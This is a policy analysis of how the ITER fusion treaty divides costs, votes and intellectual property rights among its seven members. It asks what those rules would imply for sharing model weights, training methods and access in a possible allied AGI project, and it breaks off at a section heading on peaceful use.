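# ITER's equal rights to technology and what they suggest for an allied AGI project

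## ITER, its members and what each one pays

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Seven members are building it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, which hosts the reactor, pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the other six pay about 9 per cent each. But their treaty gives all seven the same rights to technology created in the project. That makes ITER a possible precedent for a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

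### What the machine is for

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER's fuel is deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, which must reach about 150 million degrees Celsius to fuse at a useful rate. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and magnets keep it away from the walls of a ring-shaped steel chamber. Physicists call this kind of machine a tokamak.

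ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 to 600 seconds at a time, according to its *FAQs*. The best ratio of fusion power to heating power in any magnetic machine so far is 0.67, which the Joint European Torus in Britain reached in the 1990s. ITER's planned tenfold gain counts only the heat that goes into the plasma, not the electricity for the magnets, the cooling plant and everything else on the site, and ITER will not generate electricity. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) states in Article 2 that the purpose is to demonstrate that fusion energy is scientifically and technologically feasible for peaceful ends. Members are paying for knowledge they hope to use later in their own demonstration power plants.

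### The members and the bargain over the site

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, represents the 27 EU countries in ITER. Switzerland rejoined the European side in 2026 after several years outside. Britain lost its place when it left the EU and Euratom, and in 2023 it decided against a new association. ITER still honours existing contracts with British companies but generally signs no new ones.

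The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the negotiations that formed the group. They opened in November 2001 among Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia. China and the United States joined in February 2003 and Korea in June. Canada withdrew that December, and India joined two years later. The hardest question was where to build. Europe offered Cadarache and Japan offered Rokkasho, and the talks were deadlocked by December 2003 and remained so until June 2005.

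Japan gave way in return for concessions. Europe agreed to support a Japanese nominee for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share of the costs would justify. It also let Japanese suppliers make some of the components Europe had been due to provide, worth about a tenth of the construction cost. Each side also put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan. So from the start, a member's share of the costs did not reliably indicate everything it would get. The seven members signed the treaty, the ITER Agreement, in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force in October 2007.

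### Where construction stands

By late November 2026 workers had installed seven of the nine modules that form the tokamak's ring. Each module combines a 40-degree slice of the steel chamber with its thermal shield and magnet coils. Workers installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (罗, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The lift took 24 hours and left about five centimetres of clearance on either side. The module and lifting gear together weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes. ITER expects to place the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027, after which welders will close the ring.

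All the large parts of the core are now on site. The last, a European section of the vacuum vessel, had arrived by early October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Assembly is running early, with the sixth module installed almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

The members had already pushed that schedule back. Under the 2024 plan, research operation starts in 2034, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Compared with the 2016 plan, the magnets reach full energy three years later, in 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium begins four years later, in 2039. ITER attributes the delay to several causes, including the pandemic, defects in the thermal shield and chamber sections, and licensing. The main scientific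 results are therefore more than a decade away, and members' gains so far have come from designing and building the machine.

All seven members remain in ITER. ITER (2026) lists senior representatives of each at the June 2026 meeting of its council, through which the members govern the project. Russia and the United States both attended, more than four years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

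### The cost shares

The negotiators fixed the shares in April 2006, with one formula for construction and another for operation.

| Member | Construction | Operation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Europe (Euratom) | 45.46% | 34% |
| United States | 9.09% | 13% |
| Japan | 9.09% | 13% |
| China | 9.09% | 10% |
| India | 9.09% | 10% |
| Korea | 9.09% | 10% |
| Russia | 9.09% | 10% |

The operating shares also apply to shutting the machine down and dismantling it. Europe pays five times as much as Korea while ITER is under construction and 3.4 times as much once it runs.

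Europe's share of construction costs is 5/11 and each other member's is 1/11, but the published percentages vary slightly. The negotiators wrote Europe's share as 45.46 per cent, although 5/11 rounds to 45.45, presumably so that the shares would add up to 100. ITER's members page gives 45.6 per cent for Europe and 9.1 for each of the others. Those figures add up to 100.2, so the 45.6 looks like an error for 45.5.

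Official documents also give Europe's share as 50 per cent and each of the other six members' shares as 10 per cent, which adds up to 110. The extra 10 per cent is a reserve. The negotiators agreed that the council could call for an additional tenth of the original estimate, split by the same fractions. If it did, the total would be 110 per cent of that estimate, of which Europe's 5/11 is 50 and every other member's 1/11 is 10.

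The EU budget funds about 80 per cent of Europe's share and France, as the host state, funds about 20 per cent, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). Europe's share is 5/11 of the construction, and a fifth of that is 1/11, so France alone funds about as much as Korea or the United States does. The treaty also obliges the host to provide the land, roads and utility connections at its own expense.

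All these percentages are shares of an agreed value, not of money spent. The members keep their accounts in a special currency, the ITER Unit of Account, worth 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 prices. They valued construction at 3,577.7 thousand units, or about $3.6 billion in 1989 money, and gave each component a price within that total. A member that delivers a component has met that part of its obligation, whatever the factory charged. By December 2015 Europe's overruns on the items it had promised exceeded €2 billion, but its percentage stayed the same.

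This is also why nobody can give a firm total cost for ITER. In an older article, ITER estimated construction at roughly €13 billion by assuming that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. "Five times what Korea pays" is exact for the agreed value but at best a rough guide to actual spending.

### Components in place of cash

Members make most of their contributions in kind rather than in cash. In 2006 the European Commission expected more than 80 per cent of the construction resources to come in kind, including staff lent by members. ITER now puts the in-kind share at nine-tenths. The negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages and allotted them among the members. According to ITER, Korea made four of the nine sections of the chamber and Europe made the other five. According to ITER's *Fusion energy*, the central magnet comes from the United States, and Russia, Europe and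 China supplied the ring-shaped magnets that work with it. Europe also provides nearly all the buildings.

Each member delivers its contribution through a domestic agency, an organisation with its own staff and budget that places contracts directly with industry. Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. The ITER Organization, the international body the treaty set up in France, is responsible for the overall design, assembles the parts and will run the experiments.

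Sharing out the manufacturing is a clumsy way to build a reactor, and ITER concedes that it has "considerably added to the complexity of the project". In 2017 the European Commission criticised the central organisation for repeatedly changing the design while the domestic agencies paid for the consequences out of their own budgets. The members accepted the inefficiency because each wanted its own companies and engineers to learn how to build such a machine, in preparation for a power plant at home.

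Under this arrangement, inventions arise in factories and laboratories in every member's territory, so without a rule for sharing them each member would have only those made in its own. The arrangement also gives the smaller contributors some influence, because a country that pays its 9 per cent share by building four-ninths of the reactor chamber is much harder to replace than one that pays in cash. The European Commission wrote in 2006 of a "high degree of interdependency" between the organisation and its members.

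### Intellectual property and AI models

Intellectual property means legal rights over inventions, designs, writings and other products of the mind. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years, in exchange for publishing how it works. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner protects by keeping it confidential. A licence is the owner's permission to use the property. If the licence is non-exclusive, the owner keeps the property and can license it to others too. If it is royalty-free, the user pays no fee for each use.

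Anyone can read a patent, so a licence to one is useful at once, but a licence to a trade secret is worth little until the owner hands over the information.

Know-how is confidential technical knowledge, much of it learned by doing the work. The last European section of ITER's chamber took 16 years to make, and the director of Fusion for Energy said his team had drawn on the experience of the Korean engineers who built the other sections, 24tv.ua reported. Some of that experience is written down in manuals and test records, but the rest stays in people's heads. ITER's intellectual property rules can cover know-how only if it has been documented.

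An AI model has its own version of these layers. Its core is the weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers produce them through training, in which computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers step by step to improve the results. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model without repeating the training or asking the developer.

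Training methods are the code, data preparation and algorithms that a developer needs to produce a model, and the order in which to apply them. Developers also need know-how, for instance to recognise early that a costly training run is going wrong. A country that received the weights without these methods and know-how could use and adapt today's model but would struggle to build the next one.

Most users of the leading models get neither. They have hosted access, meaning they send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. Hosted access can be very useful, but it lasts only as long as the provider allows, and the provider decides which version runs and what it will refuse to do.

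### From fusion to AGI

Korea contributes a fifth as much as Europe to building ITER and has the same rights to the technology it produces. Could a country that contributed a small share of the money, components or researchers for a US-led AGI project expect equal rights too? If so, would equal rights mean a copy of the weights, the training methods, or an account on an American server?

Europe pays more than the other members because it is the host, and in return it gets the site and a large share of the contracts, but no better rights to the technology. In an allied AGI project the United States would presumably be in Europe's position, as host and largest contributor, and would have to accept equal rights for partners who paid far less. It would have less reason than Europe to accept this. ITER says that no single member has the money and technical resources to build the machine alone,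 while American companies already build leading AI models without a treaty or foreign governments as co-owners.

As of late 2026, a US-led allied project to build AGI exists only in published proposals, including one modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat and another that starts from the F-35 fighter programme.

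## How ITER's treaty shares technology created in the project

All seven ITER members may use the project's inventions free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. They can also get a licence to use them in a commercial fusion plant, but may have to pay for it. They usually have no right to a licence for uses outside fusion. These rules are in Article 10 of the ITER Agreement and its Annex on Information and Intellectual Property (the IP Annex), both published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

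### Equal benefits and equitable ones

Article 10(1) requires the members and the ITER Organization to support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate under the treaty. They must also implement the article and the annex in an "equal and non-discriminatory" way, regardless of how much each member contributes. For example, Japan could not offer Korea a worse licence than it offers Europe on the ground that Korea contributes less.

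Article 10(1) commits members to applying the rules equally, but the rules grant broad rights for some uses and few for others. Where the annex only encourages a member to share an invention, that member can refuse all six partners and still be treating them equally.

The preamble makes a similar distinction. Members will share scientific and technological benefits "equally" for fusion research, and other benefits "on an equitable basis", which means fairly but not necessarily equally. The preamble doesn't list the other benefits, but they probably include contracts, jobs and income from selling fusion technology.

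Under Article 10(2), the ITER Organization must publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after a delay long enough for someone to apply for a patent, since publishing an invention first usually ruins the application. Countries outside ITER should therefore be able to read most of the experimental results without a licence, and membership mainly adds the right to use the engineering.

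### Who owns an invention

Under Article 4.1.1 of the annex, a member, domestic agency or contractor that creates an invention while carrying out the treaty may own it in every country. ITER has no common pool for these patents, which fall under what the annex terms generated intellectual property. Anything a company developed earlier or outside the project is background intellectual property and comes under weaker rules. Each member's law determines whether the government or the company holds the title. If two members create something together and cannot separate their parts, they own it jointly and agree on the terms.

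Article 2.4 then requires the owner's government to notify the other members and the ITER Organization "in a timely manner" and to give details, but it sets no deadline. The government must give notice again when it applies for a patent. If it decides not to seek a patent in a particular country, the ITER Organization may apply there instead.

The ITER Agreement binds only governments, so Article 10(3) requires members to write matching terms into their contracts with suppliers. The US Department of Energy, for example, attached the text of the Agreement to one of its contracts. *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013), written from ITER's legal office, explains the procedure. Before a domestic agency awards a contract, the company must declare the background intellectual property it plans to use. Once work has started, the company cannot claim that its reports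 are confidential because they contain trade secrets. This rule prevents a supplier from making something valuable during the project and then declaring it secret.

*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database in which domestic agencies and contractors declare their inventions. Specialists from every domestic agency have also met ITER's own experts once a year since 2009 to go through the details. Members can hardly ask for a licence to an invention they have never heard of, so if a supplier fails to declare one, its partners' equal rights to it are worth nothing in practice.

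### Licences for research, power plants and everything else

If a member's supplier makes an invention, that member must grant every other member a non-exclusive, royalty-free and irrevocable licence to use it in "publicly sponsored fusion research and development programmes" (Article 4.1.2). Each receiving member may sub-license it to users in its own territory for the same purpose. The clause does not mention what kind of organisation the user must be, so a private company working in a government-funded fusion programme would seem to qualify, while a public laboratory that built reactors for sale would not.

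For commercial fusion, Article 4.1.3 still requires the owner's side to make a non-exclusive licence available to the other members, each of which may sub-license it to its own companies for use at home. The article does not require the licence to be royalty-free, so the owner can charge for it. But the terms must be no less favourable than those the owner's side gives to third parties at home or abroad. A member offered a licence on such terms cannot then be refused it, and loses it only by breaking the contract. Members must also keep records of their licensing and let the others see them (Article 4.1.5), so a member can check what other customers pay.

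If an owner uses its invention in its own products and licenses it to nobody, a member has no other customer's price to compare with its own. Article 4.1.3 also does not require the fee to be reasonable, so an owner could quote all six partners the same very high price and argue that it had treated them equally.

A member that objected could not take the dispute to a court. The members involved must first consult each other. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of the ITER Council to mediate. The mediation meeting must open within 30 days and finish within another 60, and the chair then issues a recommendation. Arbitration requires both sides to agree. In practice, members have to rely on one another's goodwill and on each member's own interest in getting licences.

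For uses outside fusion, Article 4.1.4 merely encourages the owner's side to make commercial arrangements.

Article 5 shares the ITER Organization's own inventions more generously. The organisation owns whatever its staff invent, including staff lent by members, and normally also what visiting researchers invent in its general programmes. It must license these inventions free for fusion research, whether or not the research is publicly sponsored. It must also license them on no-less-favourable terms for commercial use, which the clause does not limit to fusion.

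| Use of the invention | Made by a member or its contractor | Made by the ITER Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly sponsored fusion research | Free licence | Free licence |
| Privately funded fusion research | No free licence | Free licence |
| Commercial fusion | Licence on no-less-favourable terms | Licence on no-less-favourable terms |
| Commercial use outside fusion | Encouragement only | Licence on no-less-favourable terms |

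The treaty gives no reason for the difference. A plausible one is that all seven members jointly fund the organisation's staff, whereas each member funds its own factories. Fees from the organisation's inventions go into its budget, not to any single member. But the members' industries make most of the machine, so the narrower terms probably cover most inventions from the construction years.

According to the ITER Organization's *Intellectual property*, the strictness of the duty to share depends on the intended use. People sometimes describe the arrangement, less accurately, as "equal rights to everything".

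### A Japanese welding method

Suppose a Japanese manufacturer invents a faster way to weld thick steel while making an ITER component under a contract with Japan's domestic agency. It owns the method and patents it in all seven members' territories. Japan notifies the other members. The manufacturer then licenses the method to a Japanese fusion company for a hypothetical €200,000 a year.

A public laboratory in Korea wants to use the method in government-funded research towards a fusion power station. Japan must grant Korea a free licence for that purpose, which Korea can sub-license to the laboratory at no charge. Neither the manufacturer nor the Japanese government can withdraw the licence, even if the two countries fall out. A German public laboratory would get the same licence. To build a commercial fusion station, Korea would need a second licence and would probably have to pay for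 it.

An American company plans to build a fusion power plant with private money. The United States can ask for a commercial licence and sub-license it to the company. If the other terms were the same, the fee could not exceed the €200,000 that the Japanese company pays. If another customer paid €150,000, the United States could ask for that price.

The American company has no direct claim on the manufacturer. The treaty gives the right to the United States, so the government has to act for the company. Alain Bécoulet of ITER described a similar route for companies seeking ITER's knowledge in general, saying that a company "should be nominated by a member", according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights*. The sub-licence would also cover use only in the United States, so the company would have to negotiate separately to put its plant in Canada.

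If an Indian carmaker wanted to weld car bodies with the method, neither it nor the Indian government on its behalf would have a claim to a licence, because the manufacturer employed the inventor. India's contribution to ITER would not change this. The manufacturer could refuse, ask for €2 million a year or give a Japanese carmaker the exclusive right to use the method in cars. But if the inventor had been an engineer employed by the ITER Organization, India could have asked for a commercial licence for its carmaker, on terms as good as any outside customer's.

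Finally, a fusion company in Britain, which is no longer part of ITER, has no right to a licence. If Japan wants to grant it one, Japan must follow the ITER Council's rules for licences to companies in non-member countries. Article 4.3 requires the Council to set those rules unanimously, so any of the seven members, including Russia or China, could block rules that were more generous to outsiders. Article 5.3 applies the same rules to the ITER Organization's own inventions.

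The British company can still read the published patent. In this example, the manufacturer did not patent the method in Britain, so the company could use it there without permission, unless the ITER Organization had used its right to apply for a British patent. But the patent would not include everything the manufacturer's welders had learned.

### What happens when a member leaves

Any member except Europe may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a point it reached in October 2017. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves while ITER is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the machine.

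In return, a member that withdraws keeps its licences. Under Article 9.2 of the annex, the intellectual property rights and duties, "in particular all granted licenses", continue after a member withdraws and after the treaty ends. The other members also keep their licences to the departing member's inventions. If Korea withdrew, the Korean laboratory in the example could keep using the welding method without paying.

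Article 26(3) of the treaty protects rights created before a withdrawal, so a country that left in 2030 would probably have no claim to something a partner invented in 2035. The council has to settle any intellectual property questions the treaty leaves open. A member that left now would save little on construction and would miss the years in which ITER produces its main results.

Members cannot expel one another either. When Monocle asked about Russia's place in ITER after the invasion of Ukraine, director-general Pietro Barabaschi said there had been "no change", and the magazine noted that the project had no mechanism for expelling a country. Russia therefore keeps both its seat and its licences. A government that wanted the power to cut off a partner's access to technology would need a different treaty.

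ITER's delays make it more important that licences survive the end of the treaty. The treaty runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and the last five years are normally for shutting the machine down. Experiments would therefore stop in 2037, two years before the current plan has ITER starting to run on deuterium and tritium. The council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously and at least six years before the treaty expires, so by October 2036. Even a full extension would end in 2052. Commercial fusion plants that use ITER's inventions may well be running after that, and their owners would depend on licences that remain valid.

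### What a larger contribution buys

A larger contribution brings more votes, more staff posts and more of the manufacturing. Article 6(10) of the treaty requires council votes to reflect contributions, and the European Commission's 2006 proposal set out the draft voting system. While ITER is under construction, Europe has three votes and every other member has one. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so Europe can win with any three partners, and the other six can outvote Europe only if they all agree.

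When the machine is operating, Europe will have six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, Korea and Russia two each. A decision will need at least 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States will have 12 votes between them but will still need a fourth member's vote. The Commission said the system respected contributions without giving any member a predominant position. During construction, Europe has a third of the votes but pays about 45 per cent of the cost.

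The members vote only if they cannot reach consensus. Many of the most important decisions require unanimity, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new members. Korea can block any of these decisions as easily as Europe can.

The treaty gives technology licences further protection. The council could adopt detailed rules on managing intellectual property by weighted vote, since these are not on the list of decisions that require unanimity, but the rules must stay within the treaty's IP Annex. Amending the annex requires a unanimous council decision and ratification by all seven parties. Europe therefore could not use its extra votes to take away Korea's licences or make them more expensive.

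The ITER Organization recruits staff on their qualifications, but Article 7(11) of the treaty also requires "an adequate distribution of posts among the Members in relation to their contributions". This requirement is looser than a quota and left room for Europe's promise to accept extra Japanese staff.

Component work follows contributions more closely, because members contribute largely by supplying components. A member that owes five times as much as another has about five times as much work to place, by agreed value, and normally gives it to its own companies. The council can move a component from one member to another only if the members concerned consent. Companies also gain undocumented know-how from this work, which licences do not transfer. For example, all seven members have equal rights to use the welding method in public research, but only Japan has the welders who developed it.

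### The 1992 agreement

The equal right to use inventions in research is older than the unequal cost shares. Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States signed an agreement in Washington on 21 July 1992 to design ITER together over six years. In the text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Agreement Among the European Atomic Energy Community, the Government of Japan*, the four parties reaffirmed "the principle of equality" in their status, contributions and benefits.

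Article 12 of the 1992 agreement required the parties to provide the necessary resources "on an equal basis", apart from the costs of hosting the design offices near Munich, in Naka and in San Diego. Each party supplied about the same number of people for the central design team, took on about the same share of the tasks, and had one of the four deputy directors. Because the parties contributed about equally, giving them equal rights to the results needed little justification.

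The 1992 agreement already contained a research licence almost the same as the later one. If one party's team made an invention, the other three received an irrevocable, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use it for fusion research, with the right to sub-license, and their rights continued after the agreement ended. Several other passages reappear nearly word for word in the ITER Agreement of 2006, including the test for confidential know-how and the clause that lets national law settle ownership between a government and its citizens. The negotiators evidently worked from the earlier text. Åberg (2021), in *The ways and means of ITER*, likewise traces ITER's complicated organisation to decisions of the 1990s and stresses the role of reciprocity and compromise in them.

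The negotiators of the 2006 construction treaty changed some terms of the 1992 agreement. The 1992 free licence covered all research on fusion energy for peaceful purposes. If a member or its contractor made the invention, the 2006 licence covers only publicly sponsored programmes. The 2006 treaty added a territorial limit to the right to sub-license. It also added the rule on no-less-favourable terms, since the 1992 agreement had no clause on commercial licences. In the 1992 preamble, the parties referred to equality in their benefits generally. By 2006 their contributions were unequal, and they kept equality for research benefits and promised an equitable division of the rest.

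The free research licence therefore comes from an earlier partnership of equals, and the members kept it after their contributions became unequal. An allied AGI project might have no such history, in which case its partners would have to negotiate equal rights as a new concession.

### Why Europe accepted equal rights at five times the cost

Europe was to pay much more for the same technology rights, and the extra seems to have been for the site and not the technology. The European Commission never stated this outright in its 2006 proposal, but it wrote that Euratom would bear the larger share of construction "as the Host Party". Europe's share also falls once construction is over, which fits this view.

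Besides the site and the building contracts, Europe, as host, gets a veto over council decisions on safety, licensing and environmental protection. When the project ends, France will take over the facilities, together with a fund that all the members have paid into, and dismantle them. Europe must give the other members the relevant information from the dismantling, but the IP Annex does not apply to intellectual property that France creates during that work. This small exception to equal technology rights favours the host.

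Europe probably gives up rather little by granting the other ITER members equal rights to its technology. All seven members can use the same patent, whereas only one can manufacture a given magnet, so Europe can still use an invention after licensing it to Korea. The free licence does not extend to commercial plants, so European companies can charge for that use. In return, Europe gets free research access to any inventions from the other six members' work, which makes up about 55 per cent of the construction by agreed value. If Europe had insisted on better terms because it paid more, its partners would have had less reason to share their own inventions.

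Europe also had a longer-term interest in ITER. The EU decision that set up Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, mentions the security and diversity of Europe's long-term energy supply (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007). If Europe wants fusion power, it gains from ITER being built, even when Japan and China learn just as much from it.

A fair objection to this reasoning is that Europe is paying the most while helping to train its future competitors. That was easier to accept in 2006 because no one expected to sell electricity from fusion for decades. Leading AI models already earn their developers large sums, so the host of an AGI project would be giving up something of immediate value if it shared its models on the same terms.

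Europe also accepted that, as the host, it has no right under the treaty to withdraw from ITER, though the other six members do.

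## What ITER's treaty does not share equally

ITER members' strongest rights cover inventions that arise during the project. They have weaker rights to the existing technology that companies bring to their ITER contracts, especially if it is secret. They have no right to skills that nobody has written down, and a member can withhold technology whenever its export control laws forbid the transfer. "Full access" therefore overstates what each member gets.

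### Existing patents and existing secrets

Background intellectual property comes from before or outside the project, so it can be recent. Under the definition in the Official Journal of the European Union, a process that a magnet maker developed in 2020 with its own money would count. The owner keeps it (Article 4.2.1 of the IP Annex), and how the other members can use it depends mainly on whether it is confidential.

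A patented process is not confidential, because the patent describes it. If a supplier uses one in an ITER component, the supplier's government must give the other members a free, irrevocable licence to it for publicly sponsored fusion research (Article 4.2.2). The government owes this licence only if ITER needs the process for construction, operation, research or repairs, or if the ITER Council decided before the purchase that the process was necessary. Members may sub-license the process only to research institutes and universities. A private company working in a public fusion programme could therefore use a partner's new invention but probably not the partner's background patent.

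Confidential know-how comes under stricter rules. The supplier's government must ensure that the ITER Organization has a free licence to use it to build, operate, maintain and repair the machine (Article 4.2.3), but the other six members do not get this licence. The owner must mark the information as confidential, and the ITER Organization must keep it secret and pay compensation for any misuse.

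For their own public fusion research, Article 4.2.4 requires only that the supplier's side use its "best efforts" to license the secret to them for a fee or sell them the component that embodies it. This means a serious attempt, with no promise of success. A laboratory that buys the component can use it without learning how to make another. The terms must be at least as good as those for outside customers, and once the supplier's side has offered such terms, it cannot refuse the licence or the sale.

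The annex also requires "best efforts" for commercial fusion, and it does not guarantee a licence even for background patents (Article 4.2.5). The supplier's side must try either to make the component available on reasonable terms or to license the technology. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages sharing.

| Use | New invention by a supplier | Supplier's background patent | Supplier's background secret |
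|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running ITER | Free licence | Free licence | Free licence, in confidence |
| Other members' public fusion research | Free licence | Free licence for research institutes and universities | Best efforts towards a paid licence or a sale of the component |
| Other members' commercial fusion | Licence on no-less-favourable terms | Best efforts | Best efforts |
| Uses outside fusion | Encouragement only | Encouragement only | Encouragement only |

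The ITER Organization also buys technology itself. It must use its best efforts to acquire rights that it can pass on to the members, who could then use the technology free of charge in any public or private fusion research (Article 5.2.1). If the seller refuses to grant those rights, the ITER Organization cannot pass them on.

A supplier may also improve its own secret process while working for ITER. The improvement would probably count as generated intellectual property, so the other members would get a free research licence to it. But they might not be able to use it without the process it improves, which would still be the supplier's secret.

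### Skills that nobody has written down

Under Article 1.3 of the annex, know-how can count as intellectual property only if it is unpublished, its owner has kept it confidential, and it is "in written or otherwise documented form". A welder's ability to hear that a weld is going wrong, for example, cannot qualify until someone describes it in a document.

Companies encounter this rule in their contract paperwork. Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency, explains in its *Guide to Filling in the Background Declaration* that each item must be concrete, such as a document or a patent. A company cannot list its general experience, or know-how that is "not embodied in any document".

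This prevents a supplier from claiming all of its engineers' experience as property and then restricting everything they produce for ITER. But it also means that no other member can demand that experience. The annex does not require anyone to write know-how down or teach it. A company that wanted to protect its methods could leave the hardest steps undocumented, although it would then depend on a few employees to remember them.

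### What suppliers sign

Members pass these rules on to companies through contracts. Under Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a set of model clauses, a supplier that left something out of its declaration of background technology can add it later only if it explains the omission and Fusion for Energy agrees. If the technology belongs to someone else, the supplier must obtain the rights that ITER's rules require.

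The supplier remains the exclusive owner of the background technology, but it gives Fusion for Energy a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use that technology, including secrets, as far as needed to use the goods. The treaty gives other members' domestic agencies nothing comparable, so the agency that places the contract is better off than its partners.

The model clauses also guard against a company presenting an invention it made during the project as separate work. If the company files a related patent application within 24 months of finishing the contract, without Fusion for Energy's agreement, the application's content counts as a result of the contract unless the company proves otherwise.

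In April 2008, the US Department of Energy added an ITER clause to its contract for running Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution to ITER. The clause requires the laboratory to pass the patent and data rules on to its subcontractors. The laboratory's *Technical Data* (2025) contains the current rules for confidential material.

An American supplier may normally withhold trade secrets that it developed at private expense. It must identify what it is withholding and provide "form, fit, and function data" instead. These data describe a component's size, how it connects to other parts and how it must perform. Another manufacturer could use them to produce a replacement that fits, but would have to work out for itself how to make it. For software, the data exclude the source code and algorithms.

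The supplier cannot withhold manuals or training material for installing, operating and routinely maintaining what it delivers. It must also license to the ITER Organization any secrets needed to build and run the machine. If the supplier delivers data without a restrictive marking, the government gets unlimited rights to it. The supplier then has six months to ask for a correction, but only if nobody has disclosed the data outside the government without restrictions.

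The American terms are stricter than the treaty in one respect. If another member wants a background secret for public fusion research, the supplier "shall grant" a paid licence or supply the component, whereas the treaty requires only best efforts. But the Department of Energy can waive the licence requirement for good cause, even before the company signs, and the clause does not require it to consult the other members. However, a government that excused its supplier in advance would struggle to show that it had used its best efforts.

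The patent terms follow the treaty more closely. Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Patent Rights* (2025), the supplier licenses necessary background patents free for public fusion research, and the department can waive the duty to seek a commercial fusion licence. The US government receives a free licence to use any invention the supplier makes under the contract, in any field, while the other members' free licence covers only publicly sponsored fusion research. These terms are compatible with the treaty, which leaves each member to settle rights with its own companies.

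### A superconducting wire made by a secret process

Fusion for Energy's *Supply Contract* with the German company Bruker EAS was for 37.1 tons of niobium-tin wire, a superconductor for the magnet coils around ITER's chamber. The price was €24,486,000, or €660 a kilogram. The contract had a declaration of background intellectual property attached, and the copy filed with the US securities regulator omits confidential material.

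Suppose another German company has a similar contract and makes its wire with a heat treatment it developed in the 1990s, which it documented but never patented. Before signing, it declares the process to Fusion for Energy and marks it as confidential.

Fusion for Energy learns that the process exists and roughly what it does. If its contract is like Bruker's, it can also inspect the factory, watch tests and ask for documents on the progress of the work. It may use the secret process to the extent that using the wire requires it. It can also require the company to license the process, on fair and reasonable terms, to another contractor that needs it to do work for Fusion for Energy.

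The ITER Organization can learn whatever it needs to install the wire, operate the magnets and repair them. If it needs details of the heat treatment, it gets them free of charge but must keep them confidential. Its staff come from all seven members, so a Korean engineer at the site might read those details. The engineer could not send them to a laboratory in Korea, because the ITER Organization may use the information only for the machine.

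A public laboratory in Korea that wants to make similar wire has no right to the process. Korea can ask Europe for help, and Europe must use its best efforts to arrange either a paid licence or a sale of the wire. If the company offers the wire at the price its other customers pay, Europe has probably done enough. The laboratory can measure the wire and test it in a magnet, but it does not learn the heat treatment. China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States are in the same position as Korea.

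An American company planning a commercial fusion plant would also depend on best efforts, through its own government. The company might be able to buy the wire on reasonable terms, which could be all it needs. If it wanted to make the wire in the United States, it would have to persuade the German company to license the process.

A rival manufacturer in France is no better off than one in Korea, because the treaty creates rights between members, and France and Germany both belong to the same member, Euratom. The French company has to negotiate like any other customer unless Fusion for Energy needs it for one of the agency's own contracts.

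Suppose that, while working on the contract, the German company also invents a faster way to find flaws in the wire. Every member would get a free licence to use that method in public fusion research, but only the German company would know how to make the wire.

If the supplier were American, it would provide form, fit and function data instead of details of the heat treatment. It would also have to offer Korea's public research programme either a licence or the wire. It could choose to offer the wire, so the stricter clause would make Korea's supply more secure, but Korea would not learn how to make the wire.

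### Export controls

Article 20(5) of the treaty releases members from any duty to share goods or technology where sharing would break their "national export control or related laws and regulations". Export controls are laws that require companies to get permission before sending sensitive goods or information abroad. Because the exception applies to the whole treaty, it overrides the duties to license technology and to treat members equally. If European law allowed the German company's process to go to Korea but not to Russia, Europe could refuse Russia without breaking the treaty.

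In the presentation *Export Control*, Maas (2013), the ITER Organization's contact for the subject, interpreted the article as accepting the "primacy" of members' export laws. The article also invites members to cooperate within those laws. The exception covers laws that members pass later, so a government can narrow its partners' access without amending the treaty. It must consult them if they raise the matter but does not need their consent.

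The restrictions are most likely to affect knowledge that companies also want to keep secret. According to a 2021 notice from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American export controls do not cover published design information, but can cover design refinements and production know-how. A Korean laboratory could therefore read an American patent without the US government's permission, but might need that permission to receive the manufacturing instructions.

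The United States has permitted at least some transfers. According to the notice, the national laboratories obtained licences to export technology to the ITER Organization, including its partners. Members also tried to identify problems early. In April 2009 a working group reviewed draft council policies on export control and peaceful use, according to the ITER Organization's *Export Control Group meets in Washington* (2009). The ITER Organization and the domestic agencies then listed items that might need permission, as its *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo* describes. Such lists make delays less likely, but each government still decides what may leave its territory.

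European contracts also let Fusion for Energy object to a licence for nuclear uses of new technology it owns jointly with a supplier, if the licence would harm the defence interests of EU countries. So defence concerns can restrict the transfer of new inventions as well as background technology.

### Use for peaceful purposes only

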